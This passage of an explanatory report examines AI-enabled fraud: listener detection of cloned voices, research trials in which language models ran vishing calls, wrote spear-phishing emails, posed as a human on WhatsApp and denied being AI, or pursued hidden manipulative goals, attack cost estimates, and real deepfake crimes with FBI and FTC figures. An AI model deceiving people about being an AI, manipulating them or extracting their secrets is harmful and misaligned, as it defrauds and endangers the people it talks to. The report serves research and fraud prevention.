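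Practice makes people slightly better at detecting synthetic speech. Accuracy in Müller and Choong's game rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15, and levelled off after about 20. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. They detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict, yet gave it different ratings for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. Listeners may notice a difference without recognising it as a sign of AI.

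### Whether voices like our own persuade us more

A synthetic voice can help an attacker without impersonating anyone. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, and her colleagues tested whether people find voices that resemble their own more persuasive. They focused on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), the team first studied 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices resembled theirs.

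The team then studied Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new projects. The researchers had no recordings of the backers, so they measured how close each campaign speaker's voice was to an average voice. Voices closer to the average were associated with more successful fundraising. *A Threat or a Promise?*, a dissertation covering this part of the work, reports a sample of 2,791 campaigns and describes the measure of timbre, a set of numbers that summarise how a voice spreads its energy across frequencies.

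Neither set of real pitches can prove that the voice made the difference, because people who sound alike may also share a region, a class or a way of presenting a business. So the team ran four experiments with advertisements, in which listeners placed more trust in voices similar to their own. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said the effect remained after controlling for gender and pitch, and that it matters most when listeners have little other information. The AI voices in the experiments resembled the participants' voices but were not exact copies, and Hyun thinks a closer match might start to seem creepy.

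Earlier experiments by Schanke, Burtch and Ray, reported in *Digital Lyrebirds*, did use full clones. Volunteers played an investment game with an automated partner. In games of this type, a player decides how much money to entrust to a partner, who may return some or none of it. Volunteers trusted the partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. Telling them it was a bot did not remove the effect, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell.

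So even a caller posing as a stranger could benefit from a sample of the target's voice. How much this would help in a fraud is unknown. Trusting an advertisement or a partner in a game is very different from sending someone $15,000, and none of these experiments tested the voice of a frightened relative.

### Phone lines, familiar voices and frightened listeners

Most of these tests used clean audio. A traditional telephone line carries a much narrower range of frequencies, which removes detail from real and cloned voices alike and can make detection harder, at least for machines. In *SONAR* (2025), the error rate of one automatic detector rose from about 6% to near 50%, no better than guessing, as its developers removed more of the higher frequencies. The narrowest setting was narrower than an ordinary phone line. A comparable test with human listeners would be more useful, because people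 also expect relatives to sound a little odd on a poor connection. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which cloned speech was more intelligible than human speech in noisy conditions.

Most listeners were also judging strangers. Even in Tang and Groh's study of public figures, listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78% of trials. People generally recognise a voice more easily when they know the speaker well, so a mother should have a better chance than these listeners of noticing a poor copy of her daughter's voice. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and identified the clone correctly only 37% of the time.

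Familiarity with a voice may also affect how people judge a clone they have detected. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compares people's reactions to clones of their own voice, a friend's and a stranger's. Lavan and colleagues, summarising their related work, write that people rate clones of strangers' voices as warmer and more competent than the real recordings. With a familiar voice, favourable ratings depend on how closely the clone resembles the person. Poor resemblance may therefore put listeners off a friend's clone but not a stranger's.

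The effect of stress is harder to study. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and found that the task did not generally make them worse at spotting the clones. Erscoi and Kinnunen tried to influence their listeners' emotions beforehand and found no overall effect on detection. Neither experiment came close to the fear that a child is injured or under arrest, and ethics committees would probably not approve one that did. These results are therefore weak evidence that a frightened parent would spot a clone as well as a calm volunteer.

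A real call also comes with a story. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge voices in that setting more directly than most studies, using the openings of four scam calls about matters such as tax and lottery prizes. The 22 participants identified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. But the study used two human speakers and two stock AI voices, neither of them a clone, so oddities in a few voices could have produced much of the result. The participants also knew they were looking for AI. Ivory and colleagues point out that such a warning may make people more analytical than in ordinary life, where they usually assume that a voice is genuine.

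The proportion of fakes in most tests is also misleading, because typically about half the clips are synthetic, while nearly every call that sounds like a relative is from that relative. Suppose that one such call in 1,000 uses a clone, and that the person who answers is as accurate as Barrington and colleagues' listeners, who flagged 61% of clones and 33% of real voices. If the voice sounds fake, the chance that it is a clone rises from 0.1% to just under 0.2%. A demand to hand cash to a courier is much stronger evidence of fraud, because real relatives almost never make one.

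## Experiments in which AI systems deceived or persuaded people

Besides producing a convincing voice, the software in an automated attack has to keep a conversation going, deal with awkward questions and get the other person to do something. Since 2024 several research teams have tested this on volunteers, usually by giving a language model a goal and letting it call, email or message people by itself. Because the researchers chose the goal, these trials are evidence about attacks that people automate.

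### An automated caller and 240 pretend secretaries

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a telephone system built from commercial parts, including Google's speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and ready-made voices from ElevenLabs. The attacker gives it a phone number, the target's name and a persona with a purpose, a tone and a backstory. ViKing then makes the call and hangs up when the purpose is achieved or the target stops cooperating.

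The 240 paid volunteers played the secretary of an invented company, because stealing real secrets would have been unethical. Each had a sheet of public and confidential company facts and took three calls, without knowing that the callers were machines. Two callers made harmless requests (for example, a courier asked for the address). The third tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number. The team ran the trial in four rounds of 60 people, strengthening the warnings about confidential information each time.

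ViKing got the secret from 124 of the 240 volunteers (52%), but warnings helped. In the first round, when the instructions only asked people to be professional, 46 of 60 disclosed it (77%). Before the last round, volunteers heard that criminals had already attacked the company by phone and that staff had a duty to protect its information, and 20 of 60 disclosed it (33%). With only 60 people in each round, the margins of error are wide, roughly 65% to 86% for the first round and 23% to 46% for the last, but they do not overlap.

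Sounding human mattered less than the listening tests might suggest. When told that the callers were AI, 82% of volunteers said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. If they remembered correctly, at least a third of all volunteers both recognised a machine and gave it the secret, though some may have realised only on a later call. People are used to automated calls from real companies, so they can recognise a machine without suspecting fraud.

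Longer calls succeeded slightly less often, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that people have more time to notice the deception in a longer call. But ViKing ended a call once it had the information, which also made successful calls shorter.

The trial's main weakness is the role-play. The volunteers lost nothing by giving away an imaginary employer's phone number, and their job was to help callers. There were also no human callers, so the trial cannot show whether ViKing did better or worse than an ordinary fraudster. On the other hand, the system was clumsy by later standards. In a quarter of calls it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply, while newer speech models reply in a fraction of a second. It also often interrupted people who were spelling something out.

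### Phishing emails written for one person

A phishing trial in the same year did have a human comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for a named person, profiled their work and interests, and wrote an email to match. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and divided them into four groups of about 25. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record whether they clicked a link.

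| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| One message by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Individual messages written and sent by the AI tool | 54% |
| Individual AI messages that a human could correct | 56% |

The AI emails clearly outperformed the spam, but it is much less certain that they equalled the experts' emails, because with groups this small the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, since the experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote to each person about their own field. The AI's advantage was that it saved labour. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people, and doing the same searching and writing by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person.

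A larger study of 9,000 people at a university provides better evidence that AI can match professionals. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

Older people lose a great deal of money to online fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on older people. They sent 268 emails, including one that offered a free coffee at a charity event, to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve of the volunteers clicked (11%, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 18%).

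That result is unremarkable by itself. The trial had no comparison group, and *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts the usual click rate in phishing simulations at about 9% to 20%. The 2024 emails discussed each person's research, whereas the coffee offer could have gone to anybody. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more cautious. Because of these differences, comparing the results doesn't show that AI phishing became less effective after 2024 or that students are easier to fool than pensioners.

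People who click on a phishing link also do not necessarily lose money. One participant who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

### A week with a false friend

In romance-baiting, criminals spend weeks or months building affection by text message and then steer the victim into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could build that affection.

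Volunteers, mostly from a university community, agreed to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both strangers were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had told the agent to hide that it was an AI and had built it to text like a person. It split long replies into short bursts, added small typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering. It also kept summaries of earlier days and could restart the conversation after a long silence. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and followed a similar agenda.

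On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. They also rated the AI higher on standard trust questionnaires. One volunteer had asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its denial.

The trust result is fairly solid for such a small study, since a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The app result is weaker because the gap is only about six people. Chance would produce such a gap between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The human also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners were not professional criminals. They were doing this alongside other colleagues as part of their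 normal work, and volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

The trial showed that a 2025 model could keep up a false human identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it. The model once forgot a volunteer's name, but apologizing for being forgetful was enough to maintain the deception. However, the volunteers had agreed to keep talking, so the trial did not measure how many strangers would answer a first message.

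### Changing political opinions

Trials of political persuasion are much larger, because discussions of public policy are safe and cheap to run. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

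Some of the same researchers then compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The table shows the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, and the AI's lead over each group of humans.

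| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The debaters again, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

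The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 ± 1.7 points). The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

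This matters for phone fraud because 294 words take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace, not one second. An automatic caller would therefore lose most of this advantage and perform more like the slowed-down AI. It would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater if the result carries over from text to speech, which these experiments did not test.

The AI's effect on opinions mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. This seriously limits its use in a political campaign but hardly matters to a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe a story only until the money is gone.

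### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion is poor evidence that someone will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Across experiments involving 14,779 people, they found no evidence that the AI's effect on opinions was correlated with its effect on behaviour. A model that is better than another at changing opinions may therefore be no better at getting people to act, and vice versa.

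Trials that measure actions directly are more relevant to fraud. In the last of the four 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7p, with a margin of error of roughly 3p. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

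In another charity experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how much people decided to give. Most of the 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the rest served as advisers. Some of those deciding first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with a human adviser, and some decided without any discussion. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the different outcomes. Participants here knew whether they were talking to an AI, and their partner was there to advise them, whereas the Save the Children AI had instructions to raise money. The sum was also larger, although most participants would never win it.

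Low-stakes choices seem easy to influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people each picked one of five books. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Between 22% and 61% did, depending on the version of the experiment.

Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by stirring up fear or inventing a deadline. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to move their savings into a riskier fund. Others read cards that argued for one side. The funds, food supplements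 and charities were fictitious, but participants believed they were risking or giving up part of a real bonus.

| Subject | Opinions | A step that cost no money | Own bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI had more effect than cards | AI had more effect (signing a petition) | No clear difference (donating) |
| Finance | AI had more effect | No clear difference (seeing an adviser) | AI had more effect (investing) |
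| Health | Mixed | No clear difference (seeing an adviser) | No clear difference (buying a trial) |

The finance result is the closest to fraud, since people put money into an invented fund after talking to software that encouraged them to. But the bonus at stake was only about £1, and the AI's advantage may be partly because a conversation is more engaging than a set of cards. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a figure from one country may not apply in another.

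Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive or make things up in the other. In the policy studies, the model used such tactics in 30% of its replies in the first condition and 9% in the second, but it was about equally effective in both. Removing threats and false urgency from a model's language may therefore do little to make it less persuasive.

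### Where scam trials and persuasion trials disagree

In both kinds of trial, software did at least as well in text as most of its human competitors, though apparently for different reasons. Political persuasion worked through large numbers of factual claims, but the WhatsApp agent was told to keep its messages to 10–30 words, and one volunteer praised it as a very good listener. The phishing emails were also short.

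Personal details also mattered more in the phishing trial than in the political experiments, where tailoring added little. Among people who explained their reaction, about 40% of those who received AI emails said that the personal content made them trust the message, compared with none of those who received spam. One likely explanation is that a reference to the recipient's own research helps convince them that an email is genuine, whereas people can judge an argument about housing policy without knowing who is making it.

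### What a laboratory cannot test

Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm to people in an experiment is indefensible, and ethics committees would agree. Each experiment therefore uses a harmless stand-in for the victim's savings, such as an invented password, a click, a free app or £1. Nobody has measured how often an AI can persuade people to give up money they cannot afford to lose.

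These substitutes distort the results in different directions. Role-players protecting an imaginary company probably give in too easily, while volunteers who signed up for a study about emails may be too careful. People who agree to chat for 15 minutes a day are more patient than most strangers, but a university group may know more about online fraud than a typical victim. The experiments also leave out fear, as the listening tests did.

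Field experiments on ordinary inboxes avoid some of these problems. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes one by Czybik and colleagues, who sent AI-written phishing emails to around 7,700 recipients and recorded the clicks. It also warns against treating survey answers about what people would do as a measure of what they do at work. Even field experiments have to stop at the click, because going further would mean committing theft.

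### What each success costs

The missing success rate matters less than it might seem, because a cheap attack can fail nearly every time and still make money, as in the break-even calculation for bail scams. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average, and the attack is profitable as long as *c*/*p* is less than the gain from a success.

Figueiredo and colleagues calculated that each ViKing call cost $0.385, almost three-quarters of which paid for the synthetic voice. The success rate, *p*, was about one in three among the most strongly warned volunteers, so each success cost $0.385 ÷ 0.333, or $1.16. Real victims would be harder to rob than role-players, so the table shows the cost per success at lower success rates.

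| Calls that succeed | Cost of each success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | $1.16 |
| 1 in 100 | $38.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $385 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,850 |

If each success brought in $15,000, as the call to Sharon Brightwell did, even the calls in the last row would be very profitable. The calls would break even at one success in about 39,000. If each success brought in only $136, an industry estimate for the average phishing attack, they would break even at one in about 350.

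In a trial by Figueiredo and colleagues, the strongest warnings about these calls more than halved the number of people who gave the secret away. They also raised the attacker's cost per success from $0.50 to $1.16, and the researchers suggest that teaching people about the calls could discourage attackers by making each success more expensive. The drop in disclosures is a better argument for warnings, because an extra 66 cents would hardly matter to a criminal who expects to make hundreds of dollars.

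The call cost leaves out everything that happens after the target gives in. Heiding and colleagues tried to account for some of this in phishing. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. They took this figure from legitimate online marketing because nobody has a reliable one for fraud. If 54% of people click, about 1.3% of emails lead to a payment. At five cents an email, each payment costs the attacker about $4 to get and brings in $136.

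That margin depends heavily on how much human work the attack needs. Heiding and colleagues also allowed for one minute of a person's time per email. At average American wages, this raises the cost of each success to about $50, which still leaves a profit. But in the trial with older volunteers, only 4.5% of emails led to a click. If the other figures stayed the same, each success would then cost about $48 without that minute and almost $600 with it. At that click rate, one minute of supervision per email would turn a profitable attack into a losing one, which gives criminals a strong reason to automate completely.

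Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool adds about $16,000 in costs, which an attacker paying Russian wages would recover after roughly 10,000 emails at the 2.35% rate.

Automation is not always the cheapest option. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims. Weeks of conversation use far more computing than a two-minute call, and insiders said forced labour still cost less than using a language model for the same work. The gangs also left the final demand for money to their most experienced staff, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation.

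## Impersonation crimes with cloned voices and faces

Experiments have to stop before anyone loses money, so evidence about what happens after a victim gives in comes from real crimes. In the best-documented crimes, people planned the attack, chose the target and used software to produce a voice or a face, which makes these tool cases. The evidence that AI was involved ranges from a police investigation to one frightened person's memory of a voice.

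### The video call at Arup

An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen. The employee then joined a video conference with what seemed to be the officer and several other colleagues. On the false officer's instructions, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and later discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that police were notified on 29 January 2024, after the money had gone.

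The evidence that the criminals used AI is fairly strong. Baron Chan, the police officer who briefed reporters, said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake. In *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*, he said the criminals had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. Arup has confirmed that the criminals used fake voices and images, according to *Multi-million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*, by the law firm Stewarts. That article mentions only one synthetic participant, the chief financial officer, but the police account is probably more reliable because it comes from the investigators.

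Chan also said that the videos were recordings and that the fake colleagues never interacted with the victim. The software therefore did less than the phrase "deepfake video call" suggests, since it did not have to answer questions or react to the employee. The criminals still had to write the messages, plan the meeting and get access to five bank accounts.

A recording cannot answer questions. To keep victims from asking for clarification, criminals usually say they are very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, Chan said in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. He advised people to test a suspicious participant with questions. In 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack by asking about a book that the person being impersonated had recommended, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*.

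A video meeting with a senior colleague is normally a good way to check a strange message, but at Arup the criminals staged the meeting to confirm their own story. A separate call to headquarters would have exposed them sooner, but the employee made contact only after the transfers. Technical security was little help because the criminals did not break into anything. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

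Police had made no arrests when Stewarts wrote about the case. Victims of such frauds can sometimes recover money if they report the transfer quickly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025 the team took up 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million (58%) frozen. Those cases covered many kinds of fraud, and most probably didn't involve a deepfake.

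### Messages from impersonated US officials

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that unknown attackers had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials or people who knew them. In a second warning on 19 December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI dated the activity back to 2023. The attackers had posed as state officials, members of Congress, and White House and Cabinet-level officials.

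An attack usually starts with a text message asking the target to move to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There the attacker may discuss a subject the target knows well, offer a meeting with the president, or say that a company is considering the target for its board. The attacker then asks for something, such as a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to someone else, or an authentication code that gives access to the target's contact list.

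An attacker who gets an introduction or a contact list from one successful attack can use it to start several more. People are more likely to believe a message if it comes from the account of someone they know, or from someone a colleague has introduced. Targets are vulnerable when they accept a move to a new app or number without confirming it through a channel they already trust.

The FBI states that AI generated the voice messages but does not explain how it knows. In its two warnings, it does not name the impersonated officials or report how many people fell for the messages, the total losses, or any arrests. The warnings are good evidence that such a campaign exists, but not of how much the synthetic voices contributed to it. A voice message is also easier to fake than a live call because the target cannot interrupt it.

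The FBI's description also leaves unclear whether people typed the messages, which would make this a tool case, or a language model conducted the conversations on Signal, which would make it an automated case. The trials with WhatsApp and phishing emails suggest that an automated case was technically possible by 2025.

### Family-emergency calls

Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, received a very similar call in January 2023, two and a half years before Sharon Brightwell did. She had just picked up her youngest daughter from dance practice when an unknown number rang, according to Gizmodo. She answered because such calls can come from a hospital or a doctor. That June, she told a US Senate subcommittee that her husband and her older daughter, Brianna, had been away for a ski race and that the voice on the phone sounded exactly like Brianna's, Courthouse News reported.

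DeStefano heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying. A man then said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded $1 million, which he later reduced to $50,000. DeStefano reached her daughter before paying anything, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter's Voice* (2023).

DeStefano's testimony is good evidence that the call was convincing, but much weaker evidence that software made the voice. Even calm listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment sometimes mistook one person's voice for another's, and a frightened parent who expects to hear her child could do the same with a crying stranger. But DeStefano knew her daughter's voice far better than those listeners knew the voices they heard. Without a recording of the call, an investigator could hardly tell whether the voice was a good clone or an actor who guessed well how the daughter sounded.

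Whatever produced the voice, a man made the threats and bargained. The voice only had to convince DeStefano that he had her daughter, so this kind of fraud fails if the parent can reach the child. A travelling child is harder to reach, although DeStefano's callers may not have known about the ski race.

Criminals can add false pictures to a made-up kidnapping story. In December 2025 the FBI warned about fake kidnappers who use altered "proof-of-life" media, which is supposed to show that the hostage is alive.

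### Synthetic voices in hoax emergency calls

A remote voice can also put people in physical danger. In "swatting", a caller reports a false bomb, shooting or hostage-taking so that armed police rush to someone else's address. At least two innocent people have died because of such calls, one shot by police and the other from a heart attack, according to The Week (2024). That count covers all swatting, whatever kind of voice the caller used.

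In February 2023, a panicked male voice told police in Dubuque, Iowa, that he had placed explosives in Hempstead High School. The school locked down, and officers searched it and found nothing. Vice linked the call to "Torswats", an account on the messaging app Telegram that sold such hoaxes. A call to close a school cost $75, and one meant to make police handcuff the victim and search the house cost $50.

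Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings, and Vice found that all but two seemed to use a synthetic voice. The caller could change what the voice said almost in real time, so it could answer a dispatcher's questions. A spokesman for the Dubuque police confirmed that the callers to the school had used "an automated or synthesized voice". The recordings and the police confirmation are better public evidence of how the voices sounded than exists for DeStefano's call or for the impersonated officials.

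It is less certain that the voice came from AI. Vice could not establish which program produced it, and the AI Incident Database's *Synthesized Voices Were Reportedly Used by Torswats to Sell Swatting Calls* does not identify it either. According to WIRED's *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*, investigators linked the suspect to online accounts whose search history included "Text to speech for phone call". Programs that read typed text aloud are much older than voice cloning. If the caller used one of those older programs, the calls involved little or no AI and do not count as disembodiment attacks. They still show what an attacker could do with a modern speech generator, which would sound more natural.

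The synthetic voice seems mainly to have hidden the caller's identity, and it was not a copy of the victim's voice or of anyone else's the police knew. The Torswats account later posted a hoax that it said used the caller's own voice and much the same script, but Vice could not verify this. Ashton Garcia made hoax emergency calls over internet telephone services from June 2022 to March 2023 and received a three-year prison sentence, according to the Justice Department. Hoax callers therefore do not need a synthetic voice, but one is useful to somebody who makes hundreds of calls and does not want police to compare recordings of his voice.

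A dispatcher who thinks a threat is 95% likely to be a hoax may still be right to send officers. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until the next day, but a delayed response to a real school shooting could lead to deaths. A hoax caller therefore does not have to be very convincing. Better detection of synthetic speech would only partly solve this problem, because a real gunman might also disguise his voice.

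The people at the address face most of the danger in a swatting call. Investigators traced the Torswats account to Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. He made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, according to the plea agreement summarised in the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. In some cases, police officers who were trying to help became the means of harm when they entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside.

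Filion pleaded guilty to making four of the calls, and in February 2025, when he was 18, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Filion* (2025), there were too many calls for prosecutors to charge them all. The department's account of the sentence does not mention a synthetic voice. The omission hardly matters legally, since he was guilty of making threats whatever voice he used, but it means that court statistics may not identify crimes of this kind.

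Filion used a synthetic voice but left other traces online. WIRED describes how a private investigator posed as a customer and obtained an internet address and a username. Records from Google and Discord then led the FBI to a home in Lancaster, which agents searched in July 2023. They did not arrest Filion until January 2024, about 17 months after the first calls listed in the plea agreement.

### What the official figures count

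The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It now labels complaints that mention AI, which accounted for 22,364 complaints, or 2.2% of the total, and $893 million of the losses. The table gives the figures for the types of fraud closest to the cases above. "Business email compromise" covers frauds like the one at Arup, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment.

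| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all reported losses for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
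| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI in these frauds to write thousands of different conversations and to make videos of celebrities or company bosses recommending a fund. Losses from cloned voices of relatives are much smaller. According to the FBI, victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. If each victim lost $15,000, as Brightwell did, that would be about 330 victims nationwide.

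Arup lost $25.6 million in 2024, not much less than the combined losses in all 135 business complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. The 2025 total would therefore be very different if a single company with a loss that large had failed to report it.

The label also means only that a complaint refers to AI, so it can both overcount and undercount crimes that used AI. Someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading" might mention AI in the complaint even if the criminals used none. A victim who never suspected that a voice was synthetic would have no reason to mention it. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but they usually cannot examine an unrecorded phone call.

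The FBI reports AI-related investment losses of $632 million and total investment losses of over $8 billion. It takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true of some victims, but the gap alone cannot show it, because it would look the same if most investment frauds had involved no AI.

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. It covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, although these account for almost $800 million of the $893 million in losses. People over 60 reported 39% of all AI-related losses, but the FBI notes that it did not record the AI label for this group in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 figures cannot show whether their losses are rising.

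The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). Most of the reports involved no financial loss, according to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026). Victims lost $1 billion to criminals posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to criminals posing as the government.

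These figures include all kinds of impostor scams, from cloned voices to text messages with a false name. Reports about government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of messages demanding payment for unpaid road tolls. A rise in impostor fraud is therefore not evidence of a rise in voice cloning.

Many victims never report a fraud. They may be ashamed or see no chance of getting their money back. Reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones, an FTC official said in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the FBI's figures to the FTC's may count the same fraud twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

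### Surveys and incident databases

Other sources often give much more dramatic numbers. In a June 2024 question recorded in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a legislator cited an unnamed study to say that deepfake scams in the city had increased tenfold in a year. The security secretary, Chris Tang, replied that police had recorded three deepfake video cases since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. One was the Arup fraud. In another, a group used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people.

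Both numbers could be correct. A study may count attempts to fool automated identity checks, while police count cases they know about and can classify. A tenfold increase also means little without the starting figure, because it could be a rise from one case to ten.

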